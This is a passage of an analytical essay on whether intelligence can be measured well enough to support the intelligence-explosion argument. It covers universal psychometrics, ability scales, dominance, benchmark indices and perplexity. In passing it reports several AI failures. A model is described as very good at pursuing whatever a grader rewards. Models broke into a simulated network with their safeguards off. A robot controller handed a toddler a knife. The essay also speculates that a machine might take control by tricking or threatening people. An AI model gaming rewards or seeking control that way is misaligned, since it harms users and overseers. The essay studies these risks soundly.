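The growth premise looks more promising. Researchers work on unsolved problems, often with little data, so of two systems with the same knowledge, the more efficient learner should be better at designing AI. But the formula penalises inherited knowledge. If a machine builds everything it knows into its successor, the successor will be more capable from the start but will score lower on every task that this knowledge helps with. A series of machines could therefore become steadily more powerful while their measured intelligence fell. The ARC-AGI-3 score has a different limitation. It stops at 100%, so it cannot show that a system learns far more efficiently than people, although the underlying action counts can.

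Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He claimed, among other things, that general intelligence does not exist, because the No Free Lunch theorem implies that no method beats chance across all possible problems. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that the real world is not a random sample of possible problems. For example, a simple rule for predicting coin tosses gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After a thousand heads in a row, this rule gives heads a probability of almost 100%, while a method that treats all sequences as equally likely still gives 50%. The rule works for a coin with any bias, and a person does better still by also noticing patterns, such as a repeating heads, tails, tails. Some methods are therefore more general than others in any world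 with regularities, and an intelligence explosion requires no more generality than that.

The essay also argued that intelligence depends on a body and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that people have learned to drive cars, fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon, none of which evolution prepared them for. Human children always had adults around them, so evolution did not select for brains that could develop without them. Engineers can design things that evolution never did. AlphaGo started from a large collection of human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero reached a far higher level in three days by playing against itself. The example shows that a machine can surpass a human skill without inheriting it from human culture, though Go is an easy case because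 its rules are fixed and a program can easily generate its own practice games.

Chollet's third argument was that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better research tools, yet its progress has been roughly steady despite a huge growth in effort. This is the best of the three arguments, and it gives some reason to expect diminishing returns. But human brains stayed much the same throughout that period, and the growth premise is about researchers that can be redesigned.

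By 2019, Chollet's position had softened in at least one respect. *On the Measure of Intelligence* acknowledges that the No Free Lunch theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, which does not match the tasks that matter in our world. Yudkowsky makes much the same point. The paper also accepts that machines could learn more efficiently than humans or over a broader range of tasks. ARC Prize's report on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, says the foundation is exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. The next version of the test, due in early 2027, will focus on inventing new ideas. Chollet could support measuring self-improvement and still expect it to level off, but this is a more open position than calling an explosion impossible.

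## Universal psychometrics and the scoring of abilities

A finished model can be dangerous because of what it can already do, so a measure of ability may suit the danger premise better than a measure of learning. IQ tests measure human ability, but a score only compares a person with other people, with the average set at 100. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) point out in *Measuring universal intelligence* that this makes no sense for machines, which have no species to average over. If somebody made a million copies of a weak program, every better program's score would rise, even though none of those programs had changed.

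One proposal is a scale that depends on the tasks. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) describes the wider programme, universal psychometrics, as the evaluation of cognitive features in humans, other animals, computers, hybrids and collectives of these. A task-based scale would allow people and machines to be compared, which the growth premise requires.

### From Υ to a usable test

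Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call their proposal an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate, though more time would improve it. They designed the test for any creature or machine, however slow or brilliant, so it adapts to the examinee's level. They keep the main idea behind Υ, which is to score agents in environments generated by computer programs and graded by the length of those programs. This idea comes from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of program length.

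They replace Kolmogorov complexity with Levin's Kt, which also counts running time:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p \text{ produces } x}\big[\,\text{length}(p) + \log_2 \text{time}(p)\,\big]$$

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to a program's total, which makes the search for the best program finite. Suppose the best program so far has a total of 30 bits. A 20-bit program can beat it only by finishing in fewer than $2^{10}$, or 1,024, steps, so the tester can stop it there. With ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, the tester might have to wait forever. For an environment, the running time is the time taken by its slowest response during the test.

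Other changes deal with environments that reveal little about the agent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of up to 4 would have about 95% of the weight in Υ, so an agent that excelled at complex tasks but did poorly at simple ones would get a low score. Many simple environments also give the same reward whatever the agent does. The anytime test admits only environments in which the agent can always still affect its rewards. This excludes the heaven and hell in Leike and Hutter's proof, where the first action determines all later rewards. The score still depends on the reference machine, because a hell that gave a tiny reward for the right move would be admitted unless the tester also set a minimum difference in rewards. The 2011 experiment, in which Q-learning did about as well as 20 people, suggests that a practical test isn't guaranteed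 to be relevant either.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe an environment that has a long program but is easy in practice. It is trivial except for a complicated region that the agent can reach only by one particular sequence of moves. If the sequence has 20 moves and there are two options for each, an agent that moves at random has about a one in a million chance of reaching the region.

Hernández-Orallo later based difficulty on the solution rather than the environment. His book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) treats a task's difficulty as the effort needed to find a policy that does well enough, and its chapter *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty* starts from Levin's 1973 paper on universal search. This kind of search tries short, fast programs first. Running all 1,024 ten-bit programs for eight steps each takes 8,192 steps, or $2^{13}$. The exponent is the program's length in bits,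 10, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, 3. On this definition, a task is easy if a short, fast program does it well, even if the environment's own program is long.

### Reading an ability off a curve

The book also warns that adding up an agent's results into a single number loses much of the information in them. It recommends plotting success against difficulty. Suppose a system answers many questions at each of five levels of demand:

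| Level of demand | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share answered correctly | 98% | 90% | 68% | 32% | 10% |

A smooth S-shaped curve through these points crosses 50% halfway between levels 3 and 4, so the system's ability is 3.5. The system still fails some questions at level 2 and passes some at level 5.

The system averages 60% on a test with equally many questions at each level, but 35% on a test with 60% of its questions at level 5 and 10% at each of the other levels. Its ability is 3.5 in both cases.

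### Eighteen scales for language models

Zhou and colleagues applied this method to language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (preprint March 2025, *Nature* April 2026). They measure demands with written rubrics instead of program lengths. Their 18 scales each run from 0 to "5+". Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. The well-known puzzle of where Sally will look for her marble after Anne secretly moves it might demand level 4 in modelling other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

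GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of human raters on a sample. Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models. For each ability and level, they used only questions whose other demands were no higher than that level. This left 3,785 questions for measuring Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, on which it scored 4.3.

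Comparing each of a system's abilities with the matching demand of a task helps to predict whether the system will succeed. In Zhou and colleagues' illustration, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It should fail, because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. Comparing averages would instead predict success, since the abilities average 2.25 and the demands 1.25.

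The full predictions came from a statistical model trained for each language model, using the demands of each question and how hard it was to guess. Accuracy is the probability that a question the system gets right receives a higher predicted chance of success than one it gets wrong. Random predictions score 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. The average was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks, and 0.75 on entire benchmarks that the predictor had not seen. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions directly also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but its score dropped to 0.79 on new tasks and fell much further on new benchmarks.

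This is good evidence that the scales measure something real about answering questions, but weaker evidence about anything else, because all 63 tasks are written questions with answers that a language model can mark. The strongest system tested was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024.

The *Nature* version also helps to settle a dispute about whether language models can reason. One small model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both benchmarks supposedly test mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, respectively, while a typical OlymMATH Hard question requires about 4, and sometimes 5. People who said that the model could reason and people who said that it couldn't might both have been right, but about different levels of difficulty.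 Later work has used the ratings for more practical purposes, such as choosing smaller sets of test questions in *Scales++* (2025).

### What a profile does for the premises

If abilities are scored separately, each premise can refer to a specific ability. The growth premise might be about logical reasoning and knowledge of computer science, and the danger premise about modelling other minds well enough to manipulate people. This removes the equivocation, but the argument then needs a bridge premise, because getting better at logic is not the same as getting better at manipulation.

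The results of Zhou and colleagues are mixed on this. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning improved in models that work through a problem at length before answering, so a system can gain one without much of the other. But the ability to model other minds improved along with reasoning, which is the link a defender of the argument would want, though the evidence is weak because only about 300 questions tested that ability. A defender could avoid relying on this link by requiring superiority on every scale at once, since that comparison doesn't require weighting the scales.

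The orthogonality thesis is compatible with these scales, since none of them measures goals. In the post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the co-authors hopes to add separate measures of propensities, or what a system tends to do. A paperclip maximiser with no interest in answering questions would get a low ability profile, much as it gets a low Υ. The low Υ is correct because Υ is defined as reward, but the low profile would misjudge the machine's abilities, since the tester infers them from its answers.

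"Far more" is harder to define. Zhou and colleagues intend their scales as ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. But they spaced the levels by a rule of thumb that roughly one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, which is one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. A system with an ability of 4 could therefore count as twice as able as one with an ability of 2, or as a hundred times as able, so Chalmers's rescaling problem applies here too.

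The rule also makes scores depend on a human population, since the levels are set by the share of people who can answer, though no machine's score depends on other machines. Nor can the rule define superhuman levels. By level 11, it would require questions that only one person in ten billion can answer, and the world has fewer people than that. In practice, the limit is much lower, because the test had very few questions above level 5 and abilities beyond that point are extrapolations.

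### Ten abilities and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) returns to human psychology and to a single number. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to correlate in people. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the list to 16 broad abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They drew ten from the rest and made each worth 10% of the score.

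| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

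GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses scores from this table.

Researchers in universal psychometrics have long resisted this approach, as in Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012). Abilities that correlate in people need not do so in machines, and fairly simple specialised programs have done reasonably well on some IQ tests. Zhou and colleagues do not consider working memory and processing speed very informative about AI, while Hendrycks and colleagues give the two a combined fifth of the total score.

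*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects more generally that psychological theory identifies the broad abilities but leaves testers to choose the weights and the rule for combining the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, which is a reasonable aim but not a finding about intelligence. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability. A perfect mind without a body could therefore score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure but at most 50% on this one.

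The choice of weights also affects how much progress the overall score shows. If only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning count, with equal weights, GPT-4 scores 45% and GPT-5 scores 90%. If only speed and the three kinds of memory count, again with equal weights, the scores are 22.5% and 27.5%. The geometric mean, another standard average, is the tenth root of the product of all ten scores. It is zero for both models because neither could store new long-term memories, so each scored zero on that ability.

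A weighted sum restores a single quantity that can mean the same thing in every premise. But the danger premise is hard to believe when it refers to this quantity. A machine that is perfect at everything except seeing and hearing scores 80%, the same as one that is perfect at everything except mathematics and reasoning. People would probably find the first machine much harder to control.

The growth premise can't be true of this score, because the score stops at 100%. A machine that only just matched a well-educated adult in all ten abilities would get the same 100% as one that far surpassed every human. Hendrycks and colleagues intended the score to identify human-level AI, and they say it is not a direct predictor of automation.

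## Dominance, or being at least as good at every task

Combining separate scores into a total requires weights, and different weights can reverse a ranking. Dominance avoids this problem by comparing systems task by task. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task in a set and better at one or more. Häggström reads "more intelligent" this way in a footnote to his reply to Müller and Cannon. He treats intelligence as having many dimensions, so increasing it means raising it on one or more of them without lowering it on any other.

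### Three systems and three tasks

| Task | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 90 | 60 | 95 |
| Translation | 80 | 75 | 40 |
| Bookkeeping | 70 | 70 | 99 |

X dominates Y because it is better at chess and translation and equally good at bookkeeping, so no weighted average of their scores can put Y ahead. X and Z cannot be ranked by dominance, since Z is better at chess and bookkeeping but much worse at translation. A weighted average could favour either of them. With equal weights X leads by 80 to 78, but if bookkeeping counts for half and the other two tasks for a quarter each, Z leads by 83.25 to 77.5.

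Dominance is also unaffected by the rescaling that troubled Chalmers, because squaring every chess score or taking its logarithm does not change the order of the scores. Chess and translation can even be scored in different units, since dominance does not require comparing a point in one with a point in the other.

However, dominance leaves most pairs of systems unranked. Suppose two systems are equally likely to be ahead on each task, and the tasks are independent. The chance that one of them leads on all n tasks is $2 \times (1/2)^n$, which is 25% for three tasks and about 0.2% for ten. In practice, abilities often rise together, so dominance is less rare than that. But it is hard to detect. If a system is better at 20 tasks, and an imperfect test has a 90% chance of showing its lead on each, the test will show a lead on all 20 only about 12% of the time.

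### Why "every task" cannot mean every environment

A tester who compares policies by dominance cannot avoid choosing tasks by including all of them, because Leike and Hutter proved that no policy dominates another over all computable environments. They state the result in terms of Pareto optimality, which a policy has in a set of environments if no other policy dominates it there. Hutter had shown in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which seemed to count in its favour until the later theorem showed that every policy is.

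For each policy, Leike and Hutter construct "buddy environments" that reward it and punish its rivals. Suppose policies A and B act alike for two rounds and differ in the third. B's buddy environment replays those two rounds, then gives full reward forever if the third action is B's and no reward otherwise. If the rounds have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, B scores 1/4 more than A, so A does not dominate B. The environment's program only stores a short history and one action, so it is computable even if B is not. It also needs only a finite number of states, so the theorem also holds for much smaller classes of environments.

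A superintelligence would therefore not dominate a policy of doing nothing. If superintelligence meant dominance over humans in this sense, it would be impossible however capable machines became.

Dominance therefore depends on the chosen set of tasks, much as Υ depends on the reference machine. Different sets can give opposite rankings. Z dominates X if translation is left out, but X dominates Z if translation is the only task. The choice is still less arbitrary than a choice of weights, because once one system dominates another on a set of tasks, adding tasks or dropping some can remove that ranking but never reverse it. For example, Y does not dominate X on any subset of the three tasks.

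### Greatly exceeding humans in virtually all domains

Bostrom's superintelligence must greatly outperform humans in "virtually all domains of interest". This is stricter than dominance because it requires a large margin, but more lenient because it allows exceptions in a few domains.

Some leniency seems sensible, because a system can fail strict dominance through minor shortfalls. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Unless it tied on all of the remaining 4%, it did not dominate even the median person. A margin over humans is also impossible in some domains, such as tic-tac-toe, which a person can already play perfectly.

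But "virtually all" causes a problem when the growth premise compares each machine with the one before. Dominance is transitive, so if C dominates B and B dominates A, then C dominates A. In a chain of dominating successors, each machine is therefore better than all the earlier ones. Being better at 99 tasks out of 100 isn't transitive. Suppose a machine scores 0 on one task, 1 on the next, and so on up to 99 on the last. Each successor gains a point on every task except the one where its predecessor scored 99, where it drops to 0. Every machine then beats its predecessor at 99 of the 100 tasks, yet after 100 generations the scores are the same as the original machine's. Bostrom's own definition avoids this circle by comparing machines with humans, whose abilities stay fixed.

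Full dominance at every step rules out the circle, but it isn't enough to support the growth premise. A successor dominates its predecessor if it gains one point on one task without getting worse at any other, and a long series of such gains might never reach the human level on the other tasks. Calling a system "far more intelligent" than humans requires a margin, such as twice the best human's score on each task. Such margins require a meaningful unit for every task, although the units can differ between tasks.

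Whether the orthogonality thesis holds depends on which tasks are on the list. Häggström counts ethical reasoning as a domain of interest, so a machine that dominated humans would be at least as good at it as they are. As Dung argued, it could have that ability and not care about morality. A score for doing what people want, however, depends partly on the machine's goals. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also says it is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will reward. A machine could score low on following a user's wishes because it misunderstands them or because it is aiming at something else. For the orthogonality thesis to hold, the list must include only tasks on which the second cause doesn't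 lower the score.

### How uneven AI was in late 2026

AI was strongest in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that dates from 1859, appeared in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the proof came through Anthropic's model Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

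Models have done much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked them to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs with a clear winner. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same winner 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

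This evidence is weaker than the mathematical results. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. The test also measures agreement with researchers, whose agreement with one another was only 53% before the discussions. One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

A test with known answers gives a somewhat better picture. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) pairs experiments from published machine learning papers with versions that contain one deliberate flaw. Claude Opus 5 identified the sounder version 77.9% of the time. Models often changed their answer when the order of the two versions was reversed, and they tended to prefer flawed designs that looked more specific or conventional. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that only 86% of their 1,858 pairs are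 valid, so some of the apparent mistakes may be due to invalid pairs.

"Research judgement" may itself be several tasks. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. They also cite analyses in which AI already exceeds human experts at experimental research taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found a different weakness. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers went on to use. In a blinded review, experts marked the AI proposals down least for presentation and most for their chances of success. Even if a machine is ahead when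 "research" counts as one task, neither side might dominate once it is split into choosing questions, designing studies and predicting success.

The contrast with mathematics is starkest when a model has to control a body. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested language models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised every task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only its own notes and code from practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. A person steering the same robot might also struggle with its three-fingered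 hands, so part of the gap may be due to the hardware. Even so, anyone who can load a washing machine is better at one task than a model that can solve research-level mathematics, which is enough to prevent dominance.

A model can also lose abilities it seems to have when it has to control a body instead of answering in writing. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on the same six everyday situations, both in writing and as controllers of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to expose failures, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real home. Still, written tests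 can make a machine look closer to dominance than it is.

These gaps may not last. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best system's relative ability at robot control rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the year before. On five benchmarks Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the same three months. Most tasks with real robots remained unsolved. Progress at this rate makes it risky to rely on any current weakness. But dominance requires that no weakness remain, and fast progress does not guarantee that they will all disappear together.

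The leading models don't dominate one another either. *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user ptd (2026), quotes general scores from Artificial Analysis of 64.6 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable's average can be higher only if it beat Astra on at least one of the scores averaged, but Astra did better in the robot test, so each model is better than the other at something. Astra also costs less than a sixth as much, which is another advantage if the comparison includes price.

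A new model doesn't have to dominate the one it replaces, either. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "mixed changes relative to earlier models" in biological ability. Mowshowitz thought models no longer had trouble understanding what users want, until GPT-6.2 Astra had that problem again. If the growth premise requires each machine to dominate its predecessor, recent progress doesn't fit it, despite being very fast. The premise can still be true over longer periods, since a machine several generations later could dominate the original even if some machines in between didn't dominate their predecessors.

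### Danger without dominance

The danger premise is plausible if a machine dominates every human at the tasks that determine who is in control. These might include planning, persuasion, breaking into computers, weapons design and running an economy. To dominate every human, the machine must be at least as good as the best person at each task, and no single person is that good at all of them. People also act through companies, armies and governments, so the comparison should include what organisations can do. The machine would also need access to money, equipment or willing helpers. If it had that access and was at least as capable as those organisations, it is hard to see how people could be confident of keeping control.

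But the danger may come much earlier. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute tested both models on a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and in which nobody had planted a way in. Both models broke in without human help, so the model that failed to load a washing machine was still able to take over the network. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and no defenders were trying to stop them, so the result does not show that either model could do the same to a well-guarded company.

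A single task at which a machine is worse than people is enough to stop it from dominating them, but the harm it can do may depend on the task at which it is strongest. A machine that could shut down every hospital's computers but couldn't do housework would be dangerous without dominating anyone, so a lack of dominance is no evidence of safety. Dominance on a badly chosen list of tasks is no evidence of danger either. AlphaGo, Müller and Cannon's example of a harmless machine, dominates all humans on a list that contains only Go.

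A defender of the risk argument has to use the same list of tasks in every premise, but each relevant task added to the list makes the danger premise more plausible and the growth premise harder to satisfy. For example, a machine would need robot control to keep power stations and chip factories running without people. It would not need robot control if it could pay, trick or threaten people into doing this work. Whether robot control belongs on the list therefore depends on how a machine would take over, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

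## Benchmark indices and text prediction as single scores

Two scores now in use do not require agreement on which tasks decide who is in control. Epoch AI combines models' results on available benchmarks into one index. OpenAI measures how well its models predict text, and in November 2026 its chief scientist proposed limits on AI development that rely partly on that measure.

### Stitching benchmarks together

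A benchmark can only compare models while their scores are not close to chance or to perfect. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020, rose from near chance to near the maximum in a few years. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, compared with 25% for guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a far better model could hardly score above 93%.

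Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, get around this by fitting many benchmarks together. Epoch AI maintains a public version of their method, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale, much as a chess website rates both its players and its puzzles. It also has a slope, a, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, gives the model's chance of success:

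$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, chance of success. The chance is 88% at two units above and 95% at three.

The models don't all have to be evaluated on the same benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0.

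| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| L | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| M | Not taken | 73% | 3 |

L's score on the easy benchmark gives it a capability of 2. Since L succeeds half the time on the hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty is also 2, and M, one unit above it, has a capability of 3. That puts M three units above K, although they have no test in common, and the curve predicts that M would score 95% on the easy benchmark. Real results never agree this neatly, so the method finds the values that best fit all of them. Ho and colleagues used around 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

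Only the gap between capability and difficulty affects the predictions. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves them unchanged, and so does multiplying every capability and difficulty by 20 and dividing the slopes by 20. The zero point and the unit are therefore conventions, which Epoch AI fixes by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. GPT-5's score is 15% higher, but this does not mean it is 15% more capable, because choosing scores of 30 and 50 would have made the difference 67%.

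Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year on the paper's scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If the best model scores 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the best model a year later would score about 65%. On Epoch's public scale, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and GPT-5 scores 150, so one of the paper's units equals roughly 21 points. GPT-3.5 scores 119 on the public scale, and the original GPT-4 scores 126. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score at the end of 2025, at 154.

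### What a point is worth

Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index grew 90% faster over two years than over the two years before, and dates the acceleration to April 2024. Whether AI itself improved faster depends on how much improvement each point represents. Critics object that benchmark results can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another.

Equal gains in a raw percentage score clearly need not be equal gains in ability. Going from never making a scientific breakthrough to making one in 1% of attempts would be a major advance for a model, while going from 50% to 51% would hardly matter. The index uses a logistic scale that spreads out scores near the top and bottom of a benchmark, but this spacing is an assumption. If a student's chance of beating a classmate in a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, each rise is one unit on the logistic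 scale, but the student didn't necessarily learn the same amount of mathematics each time. Similarly, the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

Chalmers's rescaling problem affects the index too. Write c for $e^C$ and d for $e^D$. With a slope of 1, the chance of success becomes

$$P = \frac{c}{c + d}$$

The predictions are the same as before, but successive models with capabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale now score 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so steady growth has become exponential. Stretching the scale below the level of April 2024, so that each old point there counts as 1.9 new ones, would remove the acceleration. The curve would no longer be logistic, but its predictions would be the same, so no benchmark result could show which scale was right.

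Epoch's reasons for its scale are mostly practical. The method costs little because it reuses existing results, it covers a longer period than any single benchmark, and it ranks models in a plausible order. Ho and colleagues call the assumption of a single capability "over-simplified", but they think the scores are informative enough to be useful. In tests on simulated data, their method reliably detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, which could give early warning if AI began to automate AI research. However, the simulation assumes the scale is valid, so these tests can't show whether a single capability is a sound assumption.

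A better defence of the scale is that it helps with forecasting. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checks how well each predicts later results. On three of the measures, including the index and the length of task that models can complete, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier kinds. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Straight trends on a scale are a good reason to use it to predict the next model's results, but no reason to think that each point stands for the same amount of ability.

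Agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have trained their models hardest. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Researchers also tend to design new benchmarks around what the latest models can't yet do. If that affects several measures in the same way, they could all show the same false acceleration.

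Some claims about capability require only a ranking, without units. Ho and colleagues estimate that each year developers need about one-sixth as much computing power as the year before to reach the same capability. They used the fitted scale to get this figure, but a ranking is enough to define "the same capability." A ranking is also enough for a claim that machines will reach some level by a certain date.

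### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct tokens probabilities of $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^H, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p_i$$

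A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/8 has a cross-entropy H of 3 bits per token and a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A model that alternates between probabilities of 1/2 and 1/32 also has a perplexity of 8, because 1 bit and 5 bits average to 3 bits. The logarithm of perplexity is also called the pretraining loss, and lower values of either measure are better.

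A good predictor is also a good compressor. With a suitable code, a token that the model gave a probability of 1/8 takes up about 3 bits, so a model with a perplexity of 8 can compress 1,000 tokens to about 3,000 bits. A model with a perplexity of 4 needs only about 2,000. Pachocki (2026) builds on this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that modern AI gets its intelligence from training a compressor on a very large amount of data, and that most other techniques only harness it.

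Measuring intelligence by text prediction has roots in the theory behind universal intelligence. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of its best possible compression, and AIXI predicts by favouring environments with short programs. A language model with low perplexity similarly predicts text well and can be used to compress it. Perplexity is measured on text from our own world, so toy environments do not dominate it as they do the universal intelligence measure Υ. However, AIXI also plans and chooses actions, which perplexity does not measure.

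Perplexity can rank predictors differently from accuracy. Suppose a model always gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.55. Its top choice is always right, but its perplexity is 1.82. Another model gives the correct option a probability of 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.3 the rest of the time. Its top choice is wrong in a tenth of cases, yet its perplexity is only 1.14, because it assigns such a high probability to the correct option when it is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) studies this trade-off mathematically and proves that a large class of language models must get some sequences wrong despite very low perplexity on them.

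O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models both compress a passage to 300 bits. One uses 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, while the other uses 75 and has a perplexity of 16. A simple solution is to count bits per character instead of per token.

### A limit on perplexity

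Pachocki's essay, published on 22 November 2026, proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. AI companies would promise not to cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be. Eight days after the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. They wrote that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is close to the danger premise, with "may" in place of "would".

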